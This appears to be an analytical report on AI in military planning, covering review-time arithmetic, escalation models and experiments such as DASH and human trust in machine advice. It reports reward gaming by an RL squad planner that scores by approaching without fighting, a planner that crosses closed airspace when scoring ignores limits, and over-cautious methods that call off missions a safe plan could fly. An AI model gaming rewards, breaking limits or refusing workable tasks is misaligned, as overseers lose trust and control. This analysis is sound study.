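The calculation so far assumes that a faster plan is as good as a slower one. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action to examine which of these the machine makes faster. Prediction fills in missing information, and judgment determines what the possible results are worth. When software assigns interceptors to incoming missiles, the chance of a hit is a prediction, while the relative value of a port and a fuel depot is a judgment. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so organisations make more predictions. Each one requires good data and someone to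 decide what matters, so the need for both grows.

An earlier essay by the same two researchers, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by these two requirements:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in mistaken targeting |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

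War tends to make data sparse and judgment difficult, because the enemy hides and deceives, and governments argue over what they want. A clever opponent will also change the problem once software becomes good at solving it. In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a summary of the 2022 study, Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military AI to bring more delay and confusion, not faster and more decisive operations. Their prediction concerns whole wars, so individual strikes could still become much faster.

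Language models weaken part of this argument. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay could assume that a person would have to specify the goal for every automated prediction. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents that work out many of the specifics themselves. A commander might say that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent would then choose which sensors to consult, decide what counts as evidence and resolve conflicts between reports.

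"Judgment" can mean the skill of working out what a commander would want, or the authority to decide what an army should want. Agents already have some of the skill. For example, an agent that has read the fuel reports could suggest doubling the value placed on a depot because it holds the last aviation fuel in the theatre. A better model would still have no authority to decide how many soldiers' lives the depot is worth. Better models also don't supply missing data. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, partly because the necessary data is often unavailable or corrupt.

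Davidovic agrees that human judgment matters, but thinks agents will displace it. She argues that human judgment should be a main reason why a force hits one target and not another. When agents combine the intelligence, their interpretation often determines the target before an officer sees it, so she concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use them for this work in lethal operations. Human staff officers also reinterpret a general's intent, but the general can question them and hold them responsible. Davidovic argues that people could not follow an agent's work in real time and would need another AI system to supervise it. This argument is persuasive for continuous supervision, but less so for checking the few facts on which a plan depends, because an officer can telephone a battery to ask whether its radar works without following the agent's reasoning.

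*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) proposes treating agents as subordinates to a human commander, who qualifies them task by task and accepts the risk. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at a hard task is therefore poor evidence of success at an easier one, which makes qualifying an agent more laborious than qualifying an officer. Nichols's own experience is with agents run from a home basement to find cheap computer hardware, where a mistake costs money.

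If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, the staff's work should shift from assembling information to judging it. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a U.S. Army War College study, describes the same shift. The staff can do this judging only if there are few enough recommendations to leave time for it.

### How long each decision gets

The average time for a decision follows from three numbers. If R reviewers each spend H hours a day on review, and the software produces N recommendations a day, then each recommendation gets

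t = 3,600 × R × H / N seconds

when one person reviews it. If k people must each approve it, the time per person is t/k.

Suppose the software makes 1,200 recommendations and six officers each spend eight hours reviewing them. Each recommendation gets 144 seconds of review, or 72 seconds from each officer if two must approve it. If better sensors and models raise the number of recommendations to 6,000 and the staff stays the same, those times fall to about 29 and 14 seconds. The headquarters would need 30 reviewers to get back to 144 seconds. If it instead uses the software to save staff and keeps only three reviewers, each recommendation gets about 14 seconds from one officer.

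Difficult cases need more than the average time available. Suppose that one recommendation in twenty needs 20 minutes of review, perhaps because people may be living in the building. With 1,200 recommendations, the 60 difficult cases would take 20 of the 48 available hours, leaving 88 seconds for each of the others. With 6,000, the 300 difficult cases would take 100 hours, so the officers could not properly review them all even if they ignored the rest.

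A headquarters could let software pick out the difficult cases, but then the cases the software wrongly classifies as easy get the least attention. The headquarters could also approve whole groups of targets under a common rule, which makes sense when the targets are alike. Or it could limit the number of recommendations to what its staff can examine. Commanders may find that limit hard to keep as a war continues. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and starts demanding new ones.

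Software also does not speed up human review. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. That is correct, but it justifies removing the person only when a delay of seconds or minutes changes the result. An interceptor crew may have less than a minute. A theatre staff with a 28.8-hour cycle would save almost no time by cutting a two-minute review to ten seconds, unless thousands of reviews form a queue. Commanders may still shorten the review because speed is much easier to measure than quality. *From Reliability to Fit*, also from the War College, identifies this problem in military AI generally.

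### Theatre headquarters or the unit on the ground

A theatre commander with a live map can see individual companies and could tell each one what to do. Western armies officially prefer mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and lets them decide how to achieve it. AI could strengthen either direct control or mission command.

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's view, who gains power depends on whether the commander can settle the judgments in advance. Power moves up to senior commanders if a rule covers every likely case, because they can make the judgment once and have machines apply it everywhere. If each case depends on local details, someone nearby has to judge what the machine's prediction means, so power moves down. Junior officers would then need more political sense and enough technical knowledge to notice when the data is bad.

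In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) argue that AI can free subordinates by giving them less to read. Units would send up large amounts of data, software would condense it, and each unit would get back only what its task requires. They cite research showing that decisions improve with more information only up to a point and then get worse. They acknowledge that a clear view of the battlefield tempts senior leaders to supervise every tactical decision.

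However, such a filter also shapes which options a commander considers feasible, as Annett and Giordano point out in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). A headquarters can therefore use the filter to steer subordinates who are formally free to decide for themselves. Letting units search the unfiltered data when they have doubts would reduce this problem, though a unit under fire will seldom have time to do so.

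A senior commander's attention is also limited. A general who spent 12 hours a day supervising 200 companies would have 3.6 minutes for each. A general can therefore control all of them only through software, and will interfere personally in only some cases, probably whichever look most dramatic on the map. Some tasks do belong at the top. Only a theatre staff can divide tanker aircraft among several fronts, because the commanders on each front know only their own needs. But a company that has lost its radio link needs authority to act alone, and it may be out of practice if it has spent months waiting for instructions from above.

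### One error in every headquarters

A shared system changes how errors are distributed, even when it does not make them more frequent. Suppose five headquarters each keep their own list of places that forces must not strike, and each list has a 5 percent chance of missing a particular hospital. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one list misses the hospital is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

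If all five headquarters use one shared list with the same 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one has a wrong list falls from 23 percent with separate lists to 5 percent. But an error in the shared list reaches all five, so the expected number of headquarters with a wrong list is 0.25 in both cases. With separate lists, an officer may also notice that two of them disagree. Five displays of the same record always agree, and that agreement can look like confirmation.

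Sharing is still often the better choice, because separate copies go out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how a planner with an old target list could order an attack on a place that another headquarters has since moved to the no-strike list. A common record prevents this mistake if someone has entered the change correctly. The disadvantage of sharing is greatest when an error does much more damage everywhere than it would in one place, for example when a fault makes every air-defence unit in the theatre misidentify the same type of airliner.

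AI models can spread errors in this way even when the underlying records are separate. Five staffs that use the same model will tend to misread the same kind of decoy. A War on the Rocks article warns that models which exchange data may also retrain on one another's output, so one model's mistake can become training data for another. A useful second opinion therefore has to come from a different source, such as another sensor, a differently trained model or a person who has seen the place.

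### When two automated sides react to each other

Fast decisions by one side also change what the other side does. Suppose a fault switches on one side's radar jammers near a disputed border. The other side's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and activates its air-defence radars. The first side's software detects the radars, treats them as a sign that missiles are about to launch and sends drones towards them, although neither government has decided to fight. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that people may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate act and that automated command and control accelerates what follows.

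A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules for responding. Each side answers the other's last action with one that is g times as strong, so after n responses the action is gⁿ times as strong as the first. If each response takes 30 seconds and leaders need 20 minutes to understand the situation and agree on an order, 40 responses happen before they can intervene. With g = 1.1, the last action is about 45 times as strong as the first. With g = 0.9, it is only 1.5 percent as strong. If human staffs took ten minutes over each response, there would be only two responses in the same period, and with g = 1.1 the second would be 1.21 times as strong as the original action. Speed therefore does not cause escalation by itself, but when the rules make each response stronger than the last, faster responses let both sides escalate further before someone changes the rules.

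The usual comparison is with the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared within minutes, and some shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for a penny, according to Lewis's *Flash War*. The programs followed their own rules, but together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. Human investors who sold as prices fell made the crash worse, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Officers who suddenly take control of a fast exchange they do not understand might also make it worse.

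The comparison understates the danger of war in some ways. The market had a common operator, and an automatic five-second pause in the main stock-index future helped to stop the fall. Two armies share no operator who can stop them both, as Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, pointed out in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades later, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Trading programs respond to the same public prices, while each army has to interpret actions that the other may be trying to disguise.

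In other ways the comparison makes war look too fast. A program can sell a million shares in a second, but ships take days to cross an ocean and a battery has to reload. The danger is greatest where weapons and sensors can act faster than people can decide, as in jamming, cyber operations and short-range air defence. Movements of armies and fleets still leave time for telephone calls. Governments also don't have to let software respond alone. Requiring a person to approve each strike interrupts the chain of automated responses, if that person has time to think. But Johnson, who studies AI and strategy, argues that automation can have strategic effects even when it is kept at the tactical level. A single drone attack on the wrong radar might be enough to cause them.

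Annett proposes changing the level of human control as the situation changes. People would approve each decision that risks escalation and only supervise where speed matters more. But a person or software must first recognise which decisions risk escalation, and this can be hard. In the border example, the first action was an accident that looked like an ordinary attack.

A limit on the strength of automatic responses can work even if nobody recognises the danger in time, and even if only one side adopts it. If one side's responses are 1.2 times as strong as what provoked them and the other's are 0.8 times as strong, each pair of responses multiplies the level of force by 0.96, so the exchange slowly fades. But the side with the limit must answer each attack with less force than it received, which its commanders may find hard to distinguish from losing.

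## Experiments that compare machine-made plans with human ones

A shorter planning cycle helps a commander only if the plans are still good, and few public experiments test whether they are. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, attributes the shortage to security rules and to companies' wish to keep their designs private. The most detailed results come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

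### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has divided command and control into more than 50 decision points, and each round of DASH took one function from this model. Programmers wrote software for that function, and military crews tried the software on invented problems. The experiments took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allies to take part, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*.

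| Round (2025) | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | No figure | 7 times as fast, with no more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, summer | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds, not all viable |
| DASH 3, autumn | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48 percent viable | Under a minute, 97 percent viable for the best tool |

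In DASH 2, crews had to choose the best available weapon system for each target. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a captain saying that a difficult case may need two weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this by hand and had two weeks to build tools. In the final demonstration, crews with the software competed against crews without it. The Air Force release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software produced answers in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

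Two officers on the team that runs DASH have given different figures for the speed gain. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while human crews produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software finished 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast per plan. But Collins quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, as putting the gain at 16 times. Neither officer explained the discrepancy. A 16-fold gain would cut 16 minutes to one minute, which might include the time crews spent working with the software's output. If so, the 16-fold figure is more useful, because a commander has to wait for the crew as well as the computer.

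Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance. Claude was more guarded and told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. An officer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to notice such a mistake. Henley's and Claude's accounts can both be true, since the crews made mistakes too, but Henley does not give the crews' error rate. For one tool, a single change to its algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, which suggests that some errors were easy to fix once found.

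The large number of solutions is a mixed benefit. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems gives 300 for each. If 70 percent are valid, someone has to identify the 90 that are not. Even an officer who checks only ten plans has about 95 seconds for each before the software is no longer faster than a staff that takes 16 minutes.

DASH 3 set a broader task. Crews from the United States, Britain and Canada had to draft whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. Six companies and one military team supplied the software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the results that the Air Force has publicised most. People took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their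 plans were viable, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the software worked in under a minute and was up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods. A 90 percent saving on 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so the 90 percent and under-a-minute figures probably measure different things.

### What the 97 percent figure measures

The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind each percentage. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates what software can do, especially if each score is based on few plans. If six equally good tools each produced viable plans 85 percent of the time, and judges examined 33 plans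 from each, the highest score would average about 92 percent by luck alone. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would be fairer.

The result also depends on who judged viability, but both accounts attribute the evaluation only to the Air Force. "Viable" might mean that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons enough range, which software can check before submitting a plan. It might also mean that an experienced officer would order the plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. If the judges knew which plans came from a machine, that may also have affected their scores. A stronger experiment would hide each plan's origin and have two people score it independently.

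Ohlund described the other limits in an interview with Breaking Defense. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare equipment. The organisers deliberately put people under time pressure and replaced their usual classified data with unclassified approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reorganised all of this material so that its software could read it, and the reported planning time of under a minute excludes that preparation.

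The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff plans within its own specialty. It is better evidence about unfamiliar problems with much new data, which are fairly common when several services fight together. A tool that stores every figure in the briefing would help with such problems, even if a specialist could plan better without it.

DASH 3 did not fully test how the software handled weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2. The commander of the host squadron told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key part of the experiment, but Ohlund said it was not a primary focus. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. The 97 percent score therefore does not show that the software had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant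 output), but a plan without invented facts can still use the wrong sensor.

None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The Air Force planned three more rounds of DASH starting in May 2026. Collins, writing in late June, still described only the 2025 results.

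### Faster mission analysis

Scale AI advertises a 36 percent saving in planning time alongside its work on Thunderforge, the planning project at the Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* limits the saving to mission analysis, which it says planning teams completed 36 percent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in tests by "a leading defense research organization". Neither source names the organisation. The public evidence is therefore a company's promotion and a summary of press coverage that also describes the company's e-book.

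To use the figure, a reader would need to know how many teams took part, who scored their work and whether the teams used Thunderforge itself or another Scale AI product. The phrase "36 percent faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the teams needed 36 percent less time, or that they worked at 1.36 times the speed, which would cut the time by only 26 percent.

Mission analysis is also only one stage of planning. If it takes 30 percent of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36 percent shortens the whole process by about 11 percent. DefenseScoop (2025) lists much wider aims for Thunderforge, including drafting plans and orders, wargaming courses of action and comparing their risks.

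*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a similar experiment in more detail. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students analysed a mission by hand, while two others used AI agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent read the orders and doctrine and listed tasks, assumptions and shortages. Another analysed the terrain and the enemy. A third combined their outputs into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing.

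The larger staff took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours, and the pair took two hours, or four person-hours, including an hour to set up the agents. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' mission statements clearer than the students', but the agents could not draw maps or diagrams. The AI briefing scored 60 percent overall and 90 percent when the slides that depended on graphics were excluded. It also left out some risk assessments because the instructions to the agents had gaps.

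These percentages are hard to interpret because a score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the students' briefing. The students were being compared with the AI, but their work was also the standard, so an AI briefing that corrected one of their mistakes would lose points. Weist and Kepley do not say who did the scoring, and the experiment had one team on each side. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, so newer ones may do better with graphics. The saving in labour is large enough that it would probably still appear under better scoring, provided that checking the briefing does not take up the time the agents saved.

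### From language models to reinforcement learning

COA-GPT, a research system from 2024, used a language model to draft courses of action. The researchers described the mission and the forces to the model, a person commented on its draft, and the model revised it. The researchers tried the plans in a video game. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory has since built a prototype that divides such work among three agents. One manages the task, one searches reference material, and one writes the flight plan. Such systems return a plan quickly, but Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) note in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* that a plan from a system like COA-GPT comes without a tested probability that it will break a limit, such as a minimum fuel reserve.

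*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to plans for small units as part of the US Army's NGC2 programme, which requires a built-in simulation tool. A leader marks friendly and enemy positions and a route on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that US forces already use. AGAMOTTO copies these into a simulator, where it can either play out the leader's plan or search for a better one.

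The test case was a squad of about ten soldiers ordered to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. The program received only two pieces of information at each step, its own position and the position of its objective. It tried to maximise

Gₜ = Σₖ γᵏ × r(t+k)

where r is the reward at each step and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Corbett set the rewards as follows:

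| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The enemy squad is destroyed | +5, and the attempt ends |
| The friendly squad is destroyed | −5, and the attempt ends |
| An enemy soldier dies | +0.45 |
| A friendly soldier dies | −0.50 |
| A decision brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| The squad hits an obstacle | −0.002 |
| The attempt reaches 5,000 steps | 0, and the attempt ends |

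Corbett gave the program six hours, roughly the time a small unit has to plan. It ran on one commercial gaming computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000, because a unit in the field may have no link to a data centre. The simulator worked at 50 times normal speed. Early attempts still took more than eight hours, but Corbett then brought the time below four hours and tested five versions of the method:

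| Version | Minutes | Average reward | Enemy kills per attempt | Friendly losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 229 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 155 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 209 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 212 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual casualties | 211 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five versions met the time limit, but none produced a plan that Corbett considered successful. The three with the highest rewards never killed an enemy soldier. Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a mediocre solution.

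The reward table suggests how this could happen. A squad that moves closer to the enemy at each of 5,000 steps earns 10 points without fighting, while killing ten enemy soldiers and destroying their squad earns 9.5. One version averaged 8.66 with no kills, close to what a squad would earn by walking towards the enemy until time ran out. The discount γ makes this worse, since a victory 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its full value. The only version that killed anyone had one of the lowest rewards, so the reward was a poor measure of success in the mission.

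Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably unsuitable for this use. One proposed remedy, which Corbett has not yet tested, is for the program to start from the leader's own plan, imitate its best parts and then look for improvements. If this works, the software would improve a human plan rather than replace the planner, which is a more modest aim but probably a more useful one. For a single squad, the software could already perform the simpler task of playing out a leader's plan and estimating movement times and likely firing ranges.

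### Air plans with limits

Bagci and colleagues had a program plan airstrikes in the commercial wargame Command: Modern Operations. Each plan combined six choices, giving 8,640 possible plans: when to attack the air defences, which route the strike aircraft took, which route their escorts took, what type of weapon to use, whether to send decoys, and how many defences could survive before the strike turned back. A plan earned points mainly for destroying its targets and bringing the crews home. It broke a limit if fewer than 90 percent of the crewed aircraft survived, if any returned with less than 15 percent of its fuel, or if any entered closed airspace.

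The researchers wanted no more than 5 percent of missions to break a limit. They compared several learning methods in five scenarios, training each method three times on 8,000 simulated missions and then testing it on new variations. Four of the methods show the main differences:

| Method | Average score | Missions over a limit, top recommendation | Missions over a limit, sampled plans | Missions called off, top recommendation |
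|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: maximises the score and ignores the limits | 0.686 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 0% |
| PPO-Lag: adds a penalty when the average breaks the limit | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 27% |
| CPO: restricts each learning step by the average | 0.497 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 55% |
| HardNet-PPO: chooses only among screened plans | 0.574 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 26% |

A program trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, flew through closed airspace in 1,000 of its 3,000 test missions. The scoring did not penalise this, and the forbidden routes scored slightly higher. A staff officer would know without being told not to cross a neutral border, but a program like this has to be given every such rule.

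In one of its three training runs, CPO broke a limit in 3.4 percent of the test missions, within the 5 percent allowed. But all 34 violations came from the same scenario, where the rate was 17 percent, so the average would mislead a commander about to fly that mission.

HardNet-PPO, the researchers' own method, uses five models to predict each plan's chance of breaking a limit. It normally admits a plan only if the highest of the five predictions is at most 5 percent. During training it may try riskier plans as long as violations stay within an allowance, and at the end it checks its predictions against further missions. It was the only method to keep the observed rate of violations within 5 percent in every test, both for its top recommendation and for plans drawn at random from the range it classed as acceptable. The randomly drawn plans matter because planners want alternatives. PPO-Lag's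 top recommendations were just as safe, but its randomly drawn plans broke a limit about ten times as often as HardNet-PPO's.

In two of the scenarios, the methods that respected limits usually called the mission off, even though safe and effective plans existed. To be 95 percent confident that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5 percent of the time, a program needs 59 trials in a row without a violation, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In one of these scenarios, two of HardNet-PPO's three training runs each sent the aircraft in about 60 times while exploring, and at least 54 of those missions broke a limit. The program used up its ration before it found the safe plan.

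A recommendation to stay at home can therefore mean that no safe plan exists or that the software has not found one. A staff needs to know which, because more simulation can help only in the second case. A plan can also have a perfect safety record and still be useless. One HardNet-PPO plan sent the aircraft out on 200 test missions without losing any aircraft or destroying any target. A nearly identical plan that also attacked the air defences destroyed 87 percent of the target value.

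This study reports its failures more fully than the Air Force has reported DASH's, but it included no human planners. It compared the software with a fixed rule labelled "doctrinal", which broke a limit in 31 percent of missions. The researchers caution that the rule does not represent any air force's doctrine and that they wrote it for earlier scenarios, so beating it is weak evidence that the software would beat a human staff.

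### The gap between simulation and reality

All these experiments used invented problems, and none had an enemy who studied the planner and tried to deceive it. Simulators also leave things out. Soldiers in AGAMOTTO's simulator could not take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead. A plan that crosses open ground may score well there because the defenders cannot take cover in the houses nearby. Corbett's estimate of walking times should transfer to a real village much better than any estimate of casualties.

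The enemy in the airstrike study was less cooperative. The defences moved between missions, and some kept their radars off until the aircraft were close. But the defenders did not learn from earlier attacks, even though the programs' plans were often predictable. In 72 of 105 tests, a program recommended exactly the same plan for all 200 variations of a scenario. A real air-defence commander who had seen two such raids could move a battery under the route of the third. The study did not reward the programs for the unpredictability that NATO asks of its planners.

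Wrong information is a further problem. Participants in DASH 3 received tables showing the chance that each weapon would defeat each target, and had no reason to doubt them. Suppose a real plan depends on five reports, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being true, and fails if any one is false. All five would be true 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable on accurate data, about 57 percent would then succeed. For people, the figure would fall from 48 percent to about 28 percent.

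The software keeps its lead in this calculation only because neither side notices a false report. An experienced officer might doubt a fuel figure that has not changed for three days and telephone the depot, while a tool that treats its briefing as fact would plan to use the fuel. A tool that compares thousands of reports might also find a contradiction that a tired officer misses. The organisers of a future DASH round could test this by planting a few false reports in the briefing and counting how many plans rely on them.

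## How people handle a machine's advice: experiments and accident investigations

A false fuel report does no harm if the officer who approves the plan notices it and telephones the depot. Nearly all military decision-support systems depend on this kind of check. Evidence on whether people make such checks comes from experiments and from investigations of accidents involving older automated systems.

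People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). For example, an officer might approve a strike on a bus that the software has labelled as a missile launcher. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. It might lead an officer to ignore a correct label on a real launcher.

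Researchers in aviation and medicine have long studied over-reliance on automation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed it to limited attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they are busy with other tasks, as staff are in most wartime headquarters. War on the Rocks points out that classic automation bias also requires the alternatives to be visible. A commander cannot wrongly discount a target that the software never displayed, and experiments that show people one recommendation at a time do not test for such omissions.

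### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint of a 2024 journal article, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from a few features, such as the shape of the tail, whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

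Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for those with a little more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more understand its limits.

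However, many participants had good reason to change their answers. They averaged only 53 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and the adviser had supposedly passed extensive tests. A better measure is the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share was only about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI.

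In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Apart from its first row, the table covers the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

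| Measure | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate over-reliance because they include all rounds, and the advice was right in about half of them. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates, though the cadets' rate is still much lower than the civilians'.

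The experiment is much better evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice than that they distrusted right advice. Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The data do not clearly support this conclusion, because the 516 rounds compared seem to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed a correct first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, almost the same number as in the comparison. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who kept an answer may simply have been confident in it.

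### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

Approving a strike is a moral decision, unlike identifying an aircraft in a picture. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

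This result contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, and the participants were much closer to the real task than a sample of the public would be. But a lower approval rate does not show that people checked the evidence, because a participant could accept the human reports and reject the software's without examining either. The experiments also cannot reproduce weeks of work on a long queue of targets, the setting in which journalists have reported hurried approvals in Gaza. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

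*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports how Australian researchers tested a simpler kind of advice, a text label on a video. Officer cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and decided whether to shoot an approaching stranger, who carried either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels had no effect. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

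The second round had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The cadets could also see the scene, whereas a theatre staff officer sees only a symbol on a map and the software's reasons for it. The result therefore applies more to soldiers who can see the target than to headquarters staff.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers. In October 2023 he asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had non-lethal uses, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. Their answers show which systems officers think deserve trust, but not how an officer who has already received 200 recommendations that day will treat the next one.

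### Staffs with a language model

Language models may encourage over-reliance in a new way because their advice comes with fluent explanations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that such explanations make advice seem more credible. A well-written explanation can make an officer feel that someone has already checked the advice.

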